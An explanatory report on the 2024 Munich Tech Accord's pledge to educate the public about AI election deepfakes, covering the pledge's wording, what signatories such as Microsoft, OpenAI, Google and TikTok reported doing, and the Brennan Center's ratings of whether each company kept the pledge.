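# The Munich Tech Accord's pledge to educate the public about election deepfakes

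## What did the companies promise?

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement in which technology companies promised to help stop AI fakes from misleading voters. Twenty companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of heads of state, diplomats, and military and intelligence officials. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year, according to the accord's press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). Most of the accord's eight commitments concern the companies' own products and platforms. In the last, Commitment 8, the companies promised to support public awareness of AI fakes and society's resilience to them.

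The accord had 20 original signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI, Inflection AI and the voice-cloning startup ElevenLabs build AI models. Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn run platforms where fakes can spread. The others were Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe, IBM, Arm, McAfee, Trend Micro, Truepic and Nota. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr joined later, and the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* now lists 27 signatories. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, is not among them.

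### Deepfakes and the defences against them

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. By early 2024, deepfakes had become cheap to make. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in *Meeting the moment* (2024) that a company lab had spent less than $20 on computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, neither of which he speaks. Deepfakes had also appeared in election campaigns. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, voters received automated calls in a fake Joe Biden voice that discouraged them from voting. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a liberal candidate discussing how to rig the vote circulated days before polling.

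The signatories used a narrower term, "deceptive AI election content". It covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election, or give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The definition excludes written text, such as a chatbot's written answer that gives the wrong polling date. It also excludes "cheapfakes", which are manipulations made by older and simpler means, although the signatories acknowledged that people can use these for the same purposes.

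Education against such fakes can take different forms. Media literacy is the skill of judging where a piece of media comes from and whether to believe it. Prebunking means showing people a manipulation technique before they encounter it, so that they can recognise it. The word does not appear in the accord, but an education campaign could well take that form. Content Credentials, which follow a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, are signed data attached to a file to record how it was made and edited. They help only voters who know where to look for them, which is why Smith brought them up under Commitment 8. Smith conceded that bad actors can strip the data out. A file without credentials may therefore be genuine or fake.

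### Commitment 8, clause by clause

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) is the full text of the accord. It has a preamble, seven goals and eight commitments, which are steps the companies promise to take "through 2024". A company that stopped all its public education in January 2025 would therefore not have broken its promise.

Under Commitment 8, a signatory promises to help society cope with deceptive AI election content by "supporting efforts to foster public awareness" and resilience. "Supporting efforts" is loose. A company can run a campaign itself, or pay for somebody else's, or perhaps just lend a hand. After the words "for instance" come four routes, joined by "or":

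- education campaigns about the risks, and about how citizens can learn of them and so protect themselves better against manipulation;
- tools, interfaces or procedures that give users useful context about what they see online;
- open-source tools that the company develops and releases for others who are trying to reduce the risks;
- other support for organisations and communities that respond to the risks.

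Only the education campaigns are education in the ordinary sense. A label under a video gives a user context for that video but teaches nothing that carries over to the next. An open-source deepfake detector may reach newsrooms and researchers long before it helps voters, if it ever does. And since all four routes are examples, a company could take just one, or foster awareness some other way, and still comply with the wording. Other commitments have firmer language. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a later assessment of the companies, distinguished "for instance" from binding phrases such as "by sharing best practices" in Commitment 5, and held companies to a lower standard where the wording was not binding.

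The routes also overlap with other parts of the accord. Commitment 4, on dealing with fakes that a platform has detected, already includes contextual information on AI-generated media, so a company could report the same labelling feature under both pledges.

Commitment 8 draws on two of the accord's seven goals. Goal 6, "Public Awareness", is to engage in "shared efforts to educate the public about media literacy best practices", especially regarding deceptive AI election content, and about ways citizens can protect themselves. Goal 7, "Resilience", is to support the development of defensive tools and resources, including AI literacy programmes, AI-based solutions and features that give context. Commitment 8 combines these goals but weakens the pledge on education, which becomes one of four examples and no longer has to be a joint effort.

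The phrase "media literacy" occurs once in the full text, in Goal 6, and nowhere in Commitment 8. Yet the AI Elections Accord press release summarizes Commitment 8 as "public awareness, media literacy, and all-of-society resilience". The summary also omits the words that tie the commitment to deceptive AI election content. A general course on how to judge a news source would therefore fit the summary, but under the full text somebody would have to show that the course dealt with AI fakes in elections. In the press release, the signatories also pledge to "drive educational campaigns", which is much stronger than the full text's pledge to support efforts, for instance through campaigns.

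### What the text leaves out

Commitment 8 does not specify a sum of money, an audience, a country or a language, although more than 40 countries were holding elections that year. It also sets no measure of success, so a company could have met it by paying for a single leaflet or by reaching fifty million people.

The companies also did not accept a duty to report on what they did. Commitment 6, on transparency, comes closest, but it uses the words "for instance" to introduce publishing policies, giving updates on research and telling the public about other actions, so a company may choose whether to do any of them. Goal 5 refers to collective efforts to evaluate outcomes and learn from them, but none of the eight commitments requires anyone to do this. The accord gives no role to an auditor and sets no penalty for a company that does nothing. The Brennan Center criticised these gaps soon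 after the signing.

The accord covers deceptive content made with large, publicly accessible platforms or open foundation models, or spread on large social and publishing platforms. It excludes models and demos for research, and models primarily for sale to other businesses. Signatories act "in line with their own policies and practices", and according to the press release, the commitments apply where they are relevant to each company's services.

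That last limit makes sense for most of the accord, since a signatory like Arm designs chips and has no news feed to moderate. It makes less sense for public education, because any company can pay for a class or a poster. But a signatory with mainly business customers could argue that teaching voters had no bearing on its services, and nothing in the text clearly contradicts that.

### Reactions in February 2024

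Politicians in Munich welcomed the accord. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, called it "a clear step in the right direction" (Munich Security Conference, 2024), and Věra Jourová of the European Commission promised to support the companies' voluntary actions but insisted on full compliance with the law. Some campaigners welcomed it with reservations. In Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, Lisa Gilbert of the advocacy group was "happy to see" the companies act but thought self-policing insufficient. She wanted them to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video, until adequate safeguards existed.

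In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord "largely symbolic" and suggested that its vagueness had probably helped to win over such a mixed group of companies. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told them that the language was weaker than one might have expected and that the centre would watch whether the companies followed through. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the accord's looseness, saying that each company has its own content policies and that nobody was trying to put them all in "a straitjacket".

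For Commitment 8, the most important criticism of the accord is that the companies promised what they were already doing. *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, found that the accord "largely outlines initiatives that are already underway". Its examples were rules and labels. Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI content, and Meta had announced the week before that it would label images from leading AI tools. None of these is an education programme, so the story does not establish whether the criticism applies to Commitment 8. However, a group of AI companies had already agreed with the White House in July 2023 to support the training of students and workers and to raise public awareness of AI's nature, limitations and likely impact, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading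 Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). About half of the accord's first twenty signatories had made promises to the White House that summer, according to Brennan Center (2024). The accord added, at least on paper, a focus on election fakes.

The media advocacy group Free Press criticized the companies' record. Its *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) says that between November 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped 17 policies that protected users and elections, and together laid off more than 40,000 people, with significant cuts to content moderation staff. Free Press wanted human moderators back. Accountable Tech (2024), another campaign group, wanted labels on AI content "yesterday". Hardly any of this criticism was about educating voters.

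Senator Mark Warner had welcomed the accord in Munich. In March 2026, after its end date, he still counted it among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before that year's midterm elections (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). He also called such voluntary efforts imperfect and no substitute for federal law.

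### Three readings of the promise

The wording of Commitment 8 allows at least three interpretations of how much a company had to do to keep it, and a company can satisfy one but not another.

On the *minimal reading*, a signatory kept the promise if it did something of the listed kind in 2024, even if it would have done so anyway. The words "supporting efforts", "for instance" and "or" support this reading, as does the preamble, where the companies say they will "continue to build upon" their earlier efforts. Executives described the accord similarly when it was announced. Amazon's David Zapolsky said it "complements our existing efforts", and TikTok's Theo Bertram presented it as building on continued investment, including media literacy partnerships. On this reading, a company's own account of its programmes, if true, is enough to show that it kept the promise.

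The *added-effort reading* is stricter, requiring a company to have done something new specifically about deceptive AI election content. The full text of Commitment 8 does tie the work to that content. The preamble of the AI Elections Accord text also describes all of society taking "new steps together", and justifies action on the grounds that the problem is new and the year exceptional. The drafting offers weaker evidence, since Commitment 7 and part of Commitment 1 use "continuing" for existing work and Commitment 8 does not. Smith, for Microsoft, wrote that the initiative "requires new steps from a wide array of companies" and told readers to expect announcements within weeks. Checking a company against this reading requires knowing when its programme began and whether it dealt with AI fakes or with misinformation in general.

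The *outcome reading* is that people would become better able to protect themselves. This is the stated purpose of the education campaigns in Commitment 8, and Goal 6 repeats it. It was also part of the public case for the pledge, since Smith thought a "savvy and informed public" might be the best defence of all. The reading is weak as an account of what the companies owed, because they promised to support efforts, not that the efforts would work. But people outside the companies seem to have little reason to care about the pledge unless something like this outcome came about, and showing that it did requires evidence about the people who saw the programmes, not just a list of them.

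Protection in the sense of Commitment 8 has to mean that people get better at telling fake content from real, not just that they become more suspicious. According to Michigan Public, American election officials were already worrying in February 2024 about how to make the public sceptical of what it sees online without breeding distrust of all information. They expected more candidates to dismiss real recordings as AI fakes, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. A campaign that taught voters to doubt everything would make that tactic easier.

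## What did the companies run and fund in 2024?

Almost all the evidence about the education work of 2024 comes from the companies that did it. According to the Brennan Center, they had three main chances to report: a letter from Senator Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and requests from the Brennan Center after the US election. All three were voluntary, and nobody else has checked the figures the companies gave. Warner asked which education initiatives each company had started in countries holding elections, and what the "engagement rate" had been. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI answered the first question but not the second.

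### Microsoft's campaign and training

Microsoft reported more than any other signatory. Its main effort for voters was a public awareness campaign, "Check, Recheck, Vote", which started in all 27 EU countries in May 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections. It ran similar campaigns in Britain and France before their national elections that summer, and then in the United States, where its *Combatting AI Deepfakes* promised a launch before the first party convention in July.

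In *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, Smith (2024) told a Senate committee that the campaign warned voters about deepfakes and encouraged them to find trusted sources of election information, look for signs of authenticity such as provenance data, and pause before sharing. The campaign also included an online quiz, "Real or Not?", which Microsoft told Warner would help people understand how hard it is to identify an AI image just by looking. On its own, that lesson gives voters a reason to doubt pictures but no way to check them. People from 177 countries had taken the quiz by September, but Smith didn't say how many people took it or how they scored.

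According to Smith, by 18 September 2024 the campaigns outside the United States had been shown to more than 350 million people and had drawn almost three million engagements (clicks and other responses). The American campaign, which Smith described as having "just begun", had been shown to over six million people and had drawn over 30,000 engagements. That is about 0.9 engagements for every 100 people shown the campaigns abroad, and 0.5 in the United States.

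These rates show that the messages rarely drew a visible response. They do not show how many people responded, since one person who clicks on a post, likes it and shares it may count three times. They also do not measure learning, because a voter may have read and followed the advice without clicking, or clicked and closed the page at once. The gap between the two rates is not good evidence that Europeans paid more attention, because the American campaign was new and Smith did not specify what counted as an engagement.

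Microsoft's reach figure is puzzling because 350 million people would be about two-thirds of the roughly 520 million inhabitants of the EU and Britain, children included. The Brennan Center recorded the figure as 350 million impressions, meaning single showings of an ad, and one person can account for dozens of those. If Microsoft counted impressions, the number of people was probably much smaller.

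Matthew Masterson, Microsoft's director of information integrity, gave final figures in a January 2025 email published by the Brennan Center (2025). He wrote that the American campaign had delivered more than 30 million impressions and more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or about one visit for every 1,500 impressions. A visit is a more useful measure than an engagement because it means somebody reached a page with real voting information. Masterson gave no final count of American engagements, so nobody can update the 0.5% rate. For the worldwide campaign, he wrote only that it had reached "hundreds of millions" of people and that "millions" had interacted with it. None of these accounts gives the cost.

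Microsoft also trained political parties, candidates, campaign staff and election authorities. The sessions for campaigns covered how deceptive AI might target them and how they could respond, including by attaching Content Credentials to their own images. Smith counted more than 150 sessions in 23 countries, with more than 4,700 participants, by September, including sessions at both American party conventions. In an email four months later, Masterson reported "hundreds" of sessions in more than 20 countries, but only "over three thousand" participants. He did not explain the lower figure, though perhaps the two counts covered different kinds of session. Both figures are well above the "nearly one thousand" participants that Microsoft had forecast to Warner.

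Few of these people were ordinary voters. Smith said the idea was for campaigns and officials to then talk to voters about the risks. Microsoft published no figures on whether they did.

The work Microsoft listed for Warner included partnerships with media literacy groups, such as the News Literacy Project, that dated from 2023, before the accord. They therefore count for little if the pledge is read as a promise of added effort. The voter campaign has outlasted the accord. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the campaign would return for the midterm elections, this time to teach people to check the sources behind an AI-generated answer.

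### The Societal Resilience Fund

On 7 May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Microsoft presented the fund as following through on the accord. It appears to be the only education programme tied to the accord for which a signatory published a dollar figure.

The announcement named four grantees but did not list the amount each would receive, and neither did OpenAI's and Microsoft's final accounts to the Brennan Center. An even split among the four would be $500,000 each, but nothing indicates that the money was divided evenly, and the wording ("several organizations, including") allows for other recipients.

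**Older Adults Technology Services (OATS)**, part of the American association AARP, planned classes and guides to teach people over 50 the basics of AI. By January 2025, according to Masterson, it had trained trainers for 93 of its partner organisations, made ten smaller grants in eight states, and distributed a guide called *AI for Older Adults* within its community of 500,000 older people. Masterson did not say how many people were taught and gave no dates, so it is unclear how much of this happened before the November vote.

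**International IDEA**, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, planned training for election bodies, civil society and the media. The first event took place in Kuala Lumpur in November 2024, according to International IDEA's *AI Literacy for Electoral Actors*. The chief electoral officer of the Indian state of Goa attended, five months after India's general election had ended. By January, according to Masterson, election authorities from 26 countries in the Balkans and the Asia-Pacific region had taken part, and sessions for about 40 more countries in Africa and Latin America were due by mid-2025. International IDEA's *Building electoral resilience from Africa to Latin America for the artificial-intelligence era* records a Johannesburg workshop in April 2025 and the completion of the series that year. The training may well help with later elections, but it came too late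 for most of those in 2024.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the standard behind Content Credentials, planned a campaign to explain labels and watermarks to the public, including how people could expect to encounter them. In January 2025 Masterson wrote that new learning materials and a website would be available in February. That was three months after the American vote and after the accord's term had ended.

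**Partnership on AI**, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, planned to improve its framework for responsible synthetic media, which offers guidance to those who build tools for AI-generated media and those who make or distribute it. The grant contributed to ten case studies, a network of practitioners working on AI and elections, and policy guidance. Any benefit to voters would come through better behaviour by companies. Masterson's account gives no dates for the work.

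In September 2024, Smith told the Senate that the grants "have equipped" these organisations to deliver AI education and training. The organisations may have had the money by then, but International IDEA had not yet held its first training, and C2PA's new materials would not come out for another five months. Of the four grants, only the one to OATS was likely to reach ordinary voters directly before the election, and the published record does not show how many it reached.

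Microsoft made another grant of unstated size to the human rights group WITNESS. WITNESS gave journalists and fact-checkers in-depth training ahead of the 2024 elections in Ghana, Georgia and Venezuela, and trained 250 more journalists, fact-checkers and members of civil society groups elsewhere.

### OpenAI's referrals to official sites

OpenAI's own contribution was mostly voting information. In May, Anna Makanju (2024), the company's vice president of global affairs, told Warner that when Americans asked ChatGPT questions such as where to vote, it directed them to CanIVote.org. OpenAI did this in partnership with the National Association of Secretaries of State. Before the European elections, ChatGPT directed users to the European Parliament's site.

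OpenAI reported to the Brennan Center that about one million ChatGPT responses pointed to CanIVote.org in the month before the American election. On election day and the day after, around two million responses referred people asking for results to news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. Both figures count responses, and one person may have received several. OpenAI did not report how many people followed the link.

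A referral doesn't teach anyone to recognise a deepfake, but it does help against fakes that give false voting information, which the accord also covers, because voters who know their polling place are harder to send to the wrong one. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had a similar feature. According to the AI Elections Accord's *Reporting Portal*, people who asked Claude about elections saw a pop-up offering to take them to TurboVote, a voting information site run by the nonprofit Democracy Works.

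Makanju also wrote that OpenAI was building "a number of public engagement and education initiatives", but the examples in the letter were projects of the joint fund. In November 2024 OpenAI and the family advocacy group Common Sense Media released a free one-hour course for schoolteachers. It covered the use of AI in the classroom, not elections.

### Google's prebunking and media literacy messages

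Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw were running a prebunking campaign in the EU with the firm Moonshot and local partners, according to a June 2024 letter to Warner from Mark Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president for government affairs. The campaign dealt with common tactics for manipulating people online. Isakowitz does not say that deepfakes were among them.

Google had run a similar campaign before Indonesia's elections on 14 February 2024. The companies announced the accord two days after the vote, so that campaign cannot have been a response to it. YouTube contributed in the EU by adding a public service message to its homepage that linked to HitPause, an existing media literacy campaign.

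In India, Google supported Shakti, a group of news publishers and fact-checkers that worked together to catch online misinformation early, including deepfakes. Members shared their findings in a common repository, and the project was to train newsrooms to detect deepfakes and use Google's verification tools. Of Google's projects, this one dealt most explicitly with AI fakes. But it taught journalists, so voters could benefit only through what those journalists published.

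Isakowitz's letter gave no 2024 audience figures for any of this. Its figures are for YouTube's election information panels, which appeared more than four billion times in 2020 and, together with public service announcements, more than two billion times in 2022. For 2024, Google reported adding Vietnamese and Chinese versions to the English and Spanish panels in the United States. Isakowitz also mentioned Google's €25 million contribution to a European media literacy fund, which predates the accord.

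In its entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* of September 2024, Google said it had supported "numerous" media literacy and other efforts but did not describe them. In January 2025 it referred the Brennan Center back to that entry. Google published no results for its use of prebunking under the accord, although prebunking was perhaps the closest thing any of the companies had to a tested teaching method.

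### TikTok's videos and Election Center

TikTok told Warner in a May 2024 letter that it would release 12 videos with MediaWise, a media literacy programme of the Poynter Institute, to make users more aware of its labels on AI-generated content. According to the Brennan Center's summary of the letter, TikTok also planned a series with WITNESS on the same subject. By September, it had published a guide to harmful misinformation in its Safety Center and developed new media literacy resources with guidance from MediaWise and WITNESS.

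In January 2025 TikTok reported over 80 million views for "new media literacy videos with guidance from experts". These are presumably the videos made with MediaWise and WITNESS, though TikTok did not name any partners there. It also did not break the figure down by country, video or date. The app plays videos automatically as people scroll, so a view does not necessarily mean that someone watched to the end, and many views may come from the same people.

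TikTok's Election Center, a section of the app with information for American voters, received more than 60 million views. It opened in January 2024, a month before the accord. Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* lists it as a planned partnership with Democracy Works to provide voting information and results. TikTok later added results from the Associated Press. The views therefore reflect interest in the election, and adding them to the 80 million would combine two different measures.

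### Smaller programmes

Meta told Warner that it was working with the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on media literacy campaigns. Its September update covered labels, watermarks and advertising rules but not those campaigns. Meta sent nothing to the Brennan Center in January. There are no reported figures for the campaigns' reach or results, although Meta runs some of the largest platforms in the accord.

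Snap, which owns Snapchat, pledged money and free advertising for a public service announcement about deceptive political deepfakes. A group of nonpartisan nonprofits was to produce it for Americans before the 2024 elections. The pledge was close to what Commitment 8 describes. But the Brennan Center's summary of Snap's letter doesn't name the nonprofits or the announcement, so it isn't enough to identify the finished film, if there was one. Snap filed no later update to say whether it ran.

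Adobe supported a curriculum that teaches students to judge images and other media. The curriculum came from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group Adobe co-founded to promote provenance data. Adobe also offered lesson plans through its site for teachers, but didn't report how many schools or students it reached. McAfee, which sells security software, launched an online "Smart AI Hub" about deepfakes and AI scams, and published articles about particular election fakes and how to recognise them. It gave no visitor figures. In August 2024 McAfee also released a product on the same subject, a deepfake detector for certain computers.

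LG AI Research said that more than 42,000 people a year take its free courses on AI technology and ethics, which are for school pupils, university students and working adults. LG linked the courses to the accord's goals in the AI Elections Accord update, but nothing in its description suggests that they dealt specifically with election fakes.

Several companies also offered technical tools. ElevenLabs released a classifier that lets anyone upload a recording and check whether it came from an ElevenLabs product. Microsoft's Content Integrity Check lets the public look for Content Credentials in a file. TrueMedia gave journalists, governments and civil society groups free detection tools. These tools can help someone examine a single file if they already suspect it and know that the tool exists.

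The table groups the main activities by what they offered. All figures are the companies' own.

| Type | Activities | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching about deepfakes | Microsoft's voter campaign and political training; WITNESS's training for journalists; Shakti's newsroom training; McAfee's hub; Snap's pledged announcement | Microsoft: 350 million reached outside the US; 30 million US impressions; 3,000 to 4,700 people trained |
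| General media or AI literacy | Google's prebunking and HitPause; TikTok's videos, partly on AI labels; OATS's and International IDEA's training; Adobe's curriculum; Meta's work with fact-checkers; LG's courses | TikTok: 80 million views; International IDEA: election bodies of 26 countries by January 2025; LG: 42,000 participants a year |
| Voting information | OpenAI's and Anthropic's referrals; TikTok's Election Center; Google's information panels | OpenAI: 1 million responses pointing to CanIVote.org; TikTok: 60 million views |
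| Technical tools and standards | ElevenLabs' classifier; Microsoft's credential checker; TrueMedia's detectors; C2PA's materials; Partnership on AI's framework | No figures for use by voters |

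## Did the companies keep the promise?

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the fullest outside assessment of the accord, rated ten of the 27 signatories as having met Commitment 8, four as having partly met it and 13 as not having met it. It based these ratings on what the companies had reported, without verifying the reports. The ratings would therefore miss any voter education that a company did not report, and could give full credit for a campaign that never ran.

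### Three chances to report

On 14 May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the signatories nine questions and asked for answers within ten days. He asked about their education initiatives and the engagement rates, and what each company had given independent media and civil society groups to help them verify media and educate the public. He told the companies that the accord's impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of what they did (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2024).

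Twenty companies eventually replied, and Microsoft's reply also covered its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not reply, according to *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), from Senator Mark Warner's office. ElevenLabs replied so late that Barnabi's *Warner disappointed with tech companies over AI misuse in election* still listed it as a non-responder in August. Zefr, a late signatory, did not get a letter.

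In its 3 June reply, Google answered the question about education together with the one about media and civil society because, as Isakowitz explained, the answers were related. That answer gave display counts for 2020 and 2022 but no engagement rate for 2024.

When Warner published the replies on 7 August, he thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement" and commended leading platforms and AI vendors for posting resources on their websites. But he saw "little indication of detailed and sustained efforts" to work with local media, civic institutions and election officials, or to equip them to deal with misuse of AI in their communities. He was most concerned that the companies had no robust system for sharing information about harmful content. He did not mention the missing engagement rates or campaigns for voters.

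The companies had a second chance to report on the pledge in the September 2024 update on the accord's website. Fourteen companies contributed, and about half of them described some work to educate the public. Google's entry had one heading for Commitments 1 to 4 and another for Commitments 5 to 7, but none for Commitment 8, the pledge to educate the public. Its brief mention of media literacy came under the second heading.

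In December 2024, after the US election, the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories if they wanted to add anything, and twelve replied. Only six companies reported on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

### The Brennan Center's ratings

The Brennan Center rated each company's three reports separately against each commitment, then kept the best of the three ratings. It labelled the lowest rating "failure to report/no progress". These are the final ratings for Commitment 8 in the Brennan Center's appendix:

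| Rating | Companies |
|---|---|
| Met (10) | Adobe, Google, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap, TikTok, TrueMedia, Truepic |
| Partly met (4) | IBM, LG AI Research, Trend Micro, X |
| Not met (13) | Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Gen, GitHub, Inflection, Intuit, LinkedIn, NetApp, Nota, Stability AI, Zefr |

The same ten companies met Commitment 8 on their replies to Warner alone. Only five met it on the September updates alone: Adobe, McAfee, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Four met it on the December replies alone, including Google, which had simply referred the Brennan Center back to its September entry, even though the Center had rated that entry as only partly meeting the commitment. Because the Brennan Center kept each company's best rating, the two later rounds did not change the result for any company that Warner had written to.

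Most of the companies' replies to Warner came in the late spring of 2024, before much of the year's education work had happened. A rating of "met" can therefore be based on a plan, and for four of the ten companies (Meta, Snap, TrueMedia and Truepic) it is based on nothing else. Snap's rating is based only on an announcement it had pledged to make, and Meta's only on the media literacy campaigns it had mentioned to Warner. The Brennan Center rated Meta's September update "not met" because it described no public education.

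The evidence behind the ratings also varies a great deal. Microsoft and TrueMedia got the same rating. Microsoft described campaigns in dozens of countries, while the Brennan Center recorded only that TrueMedia ran awareness campaigns and spoke publicly about the subject.

The Brennan Center also sometimes treated similar work differently. It marked LG down because the company's courses did not appear to deal with election fakes, yet it credited Google under Commitment 8 for election information panels and funding for general media literacy. It listed Google's prebunking campaign and the Indian fact-checking project under Commitment 3, which concerns detecting fakes. It counted OpenAI's referrals to official voting sites towards Commitment 8, but listed Anthropic's similar feature under Commitments 3 and 4. This difference may be due to how the two companies wrote their reports, since OpenAI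 presented its referrals as a way to foster public awareness and Anthropic did not.

### What "not met" means

Of the 13 companies at the bottom of the table, NetApp missed all three chances to report, and Zefr missed both of its chances. Intuit told Warner that it educated users of Mailchimp, its email marketing service, on "industry best practices", which the Brennan Center thought too vague to count as media literacy. The other ten reported on some of their work under the accord but described nothing that the Brennan Center counted as public education. Some may have educated the public without reporting it.

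GitHub and LinkedIn belong to Microsoft, whose campaigns earned it a rating of "met". The Brennan Center still scored them separately, since each had signed the accord. If Microsoft's work counted for the whole group, there would be 25 signatories and 11 failures. That seems fair for GitHub, which hosts computer code, but it is a little generous to LinkedIn, a large social network that could have run its own campaign.

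Arm is harder to judge. The Brennan Center excused it from four of the eight commitments, because nobody could expect a chip designer to police content, but rated it on Commitment 8. This is defensible, since a chip designer can pay for a class. McAfee, also excused from four commitments, met this one, but it sells to the public and already had readers for its articles, while Arm's customers are other companies. Excusing Arm would still leave 12 failures among 26 signatories.

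### New work or old work?

The ratings also do not distinguish what companies started because of the accord from what they were already doing. Google is the clearest example. The Brennan Center called Google's reply to Warner "a strong example of effective reporting", citing its media literacy investment, its election panels and a €25 million contribution to the Global Fact Check Fund.

The Brennan Center named the wrong fund for the €25 million. Isakowitz had told Warner that the money helped launch the European Media and Information Fund, which pays for media literacy and fact-checking projects in Europe. He mentioned Google's support for the Global Fact Check Fund separately and gave no amount. The Brennan Center's own appendix distinguishes between the two funds.

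Google announced the €25 million in 2021, about three years before the accord, and by June 2024 the fund had already supported 70 projects in 24 countries. YouTube's election panels go back at least to the 2020 election. Google may well deserve credit for both, but neither is evidence that it did anything new after signing the accord.

The Societal Resilience Fund, which Microsoft and OpenAI announced three months after the signing, is much better evidence of new effort. But it cannot be credited entirely to the accord, because both companies had already promised the White House in 2023 to raise public awareness of AI. A fund for AI education fits either set of commitments, and the Brennan Center asked companies about both in the same December request.

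### The companies' defence

In the companies' defense, they had promised very little. Under Commitment 8, they agreed to support efforts to educate the public, with campaigns as one example, and nothing in the accord obliged them to answer a senator or a think tank. Warner also wanted answers within ten days, when the accord had more than seven months left to run. Ignoring him may have been unhelpful, but it did not break Commitment 8. Several companies did more than the accord required, especially Microsoft, with its voter campaigns, training and grants.

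This defence is weaker for the companies that reported nothing. The Brennan Center objected that, without mandatory reporting, companies could gain goodwill by signing and never have to account for what they did afterwards. It proposed that signatories of any future accord pay into a shared fund for independent audits.

### Two verdicts

On the minimal reading of the promise, any activity of the listed kind is enough, so the ten companies rated "met" all kept it, provided their accounts are true. Four others probably did too, because the accord also covers tools that give users context about what they see. X has Community Notes, which let users add context to other people's posts. The Brennan Center rated X as only partly meeting the commitment because the company had not described education campaigns or other initiatives, but the accord does not require a campaign. LinkedIn labels images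 that carry Content Credentials, ElevenLabs lets anyone check whether a recording came from its software, and Anthropic pointed users to voting information. Including these four would bring the total to 14.

Whether IBM, LG and Trend Micro kept the promise depends on whether general education about AI counts. IBM offered courses in AI skills, LG taught AI ethics, and Trend Micro published blog posts about criminals' use of AI. The remaining ten companies reported nothing that clearly fits. Amazon came closest with a tool for checking watermarks, but it offered the tool through a cloud service for developers, and the tool worked only on images from Amazon's own generator.

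Far fewer companies kept the promise under the added-effort reading, which requires new work on deceptive AI election content. Microsoft clearly did, since it started its voter campaign three months after Munich and warned specifically about deepfakes. McAfee also did, on a smaller scale, with its new online hub and its articles about particular election fakes. OpenAI did so through the joint fund, although many of the fund's results came too late for the 2024 elections.

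Three more companies can reasonably claim to have kept the promise. TikTok made new videos with MediaWise, though they explained AI labels in general. Google supported deepfake training for Indian newsrooms before India's election, and Truepic held a workshop for Mexican photojournalists before Mexico's. Adobe's curriculum was for students and was not about elections. Meta, Snap and TrueMedia published too little to judge whether they kept the promise.

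About half of the signatories kept the promise if it required only some relevant activity, and three to six kept it if it required something new. Both counts rely on the companies' own accounts.

### After the accord

The commitments ran only through 2024, and the signatories do not appear to have agreed on a successor. In November 2024, the Munich Security Conference brought signatories together with senior decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro. In February 2025, according to its page on the AI Elections Accord, it held a roundtable on the accord with 25 representatives of technology companies, government, academia and civil society.

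By then some companies were cutting back related work. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The same month, Google told the European Commission it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos. Neither decision broke Commitment 8, which had expired and did not mention fact-checking. But four months before its announcement, Meta had cited its "robust network of third-party fact checking partners" in its update on the accord. In August 2026, 18 members of Congress wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's retreat from election safeguards (Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*, 2026).

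Senator Mark Warner also kept writing to companies, but he asked for less public education. In March 2026 he sent a letter to 17 companies. About half had signed the accord, and the others included Midjourney, Reddit and Bluesky. His office published a list of 16 measures he wanted before the midterm elections, most of them about labelling, detecting and reporting fakes. Only one mentioned educating the public. In it, he asked platforms to help independent media and civil society do this, but he made no similar request of companies that make AI models. Warner published the companies' replies in 2024, but he does not seem to have done so this time.

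In October 2026 Warner criticized the companies more harshly, but public education had almost dropped out of the debate. He told reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 large technology companies, and that they had "hugely failed" to take down or clearly label AI fakes (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). Other senior Democrats were pressing the companies at the same time about false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).

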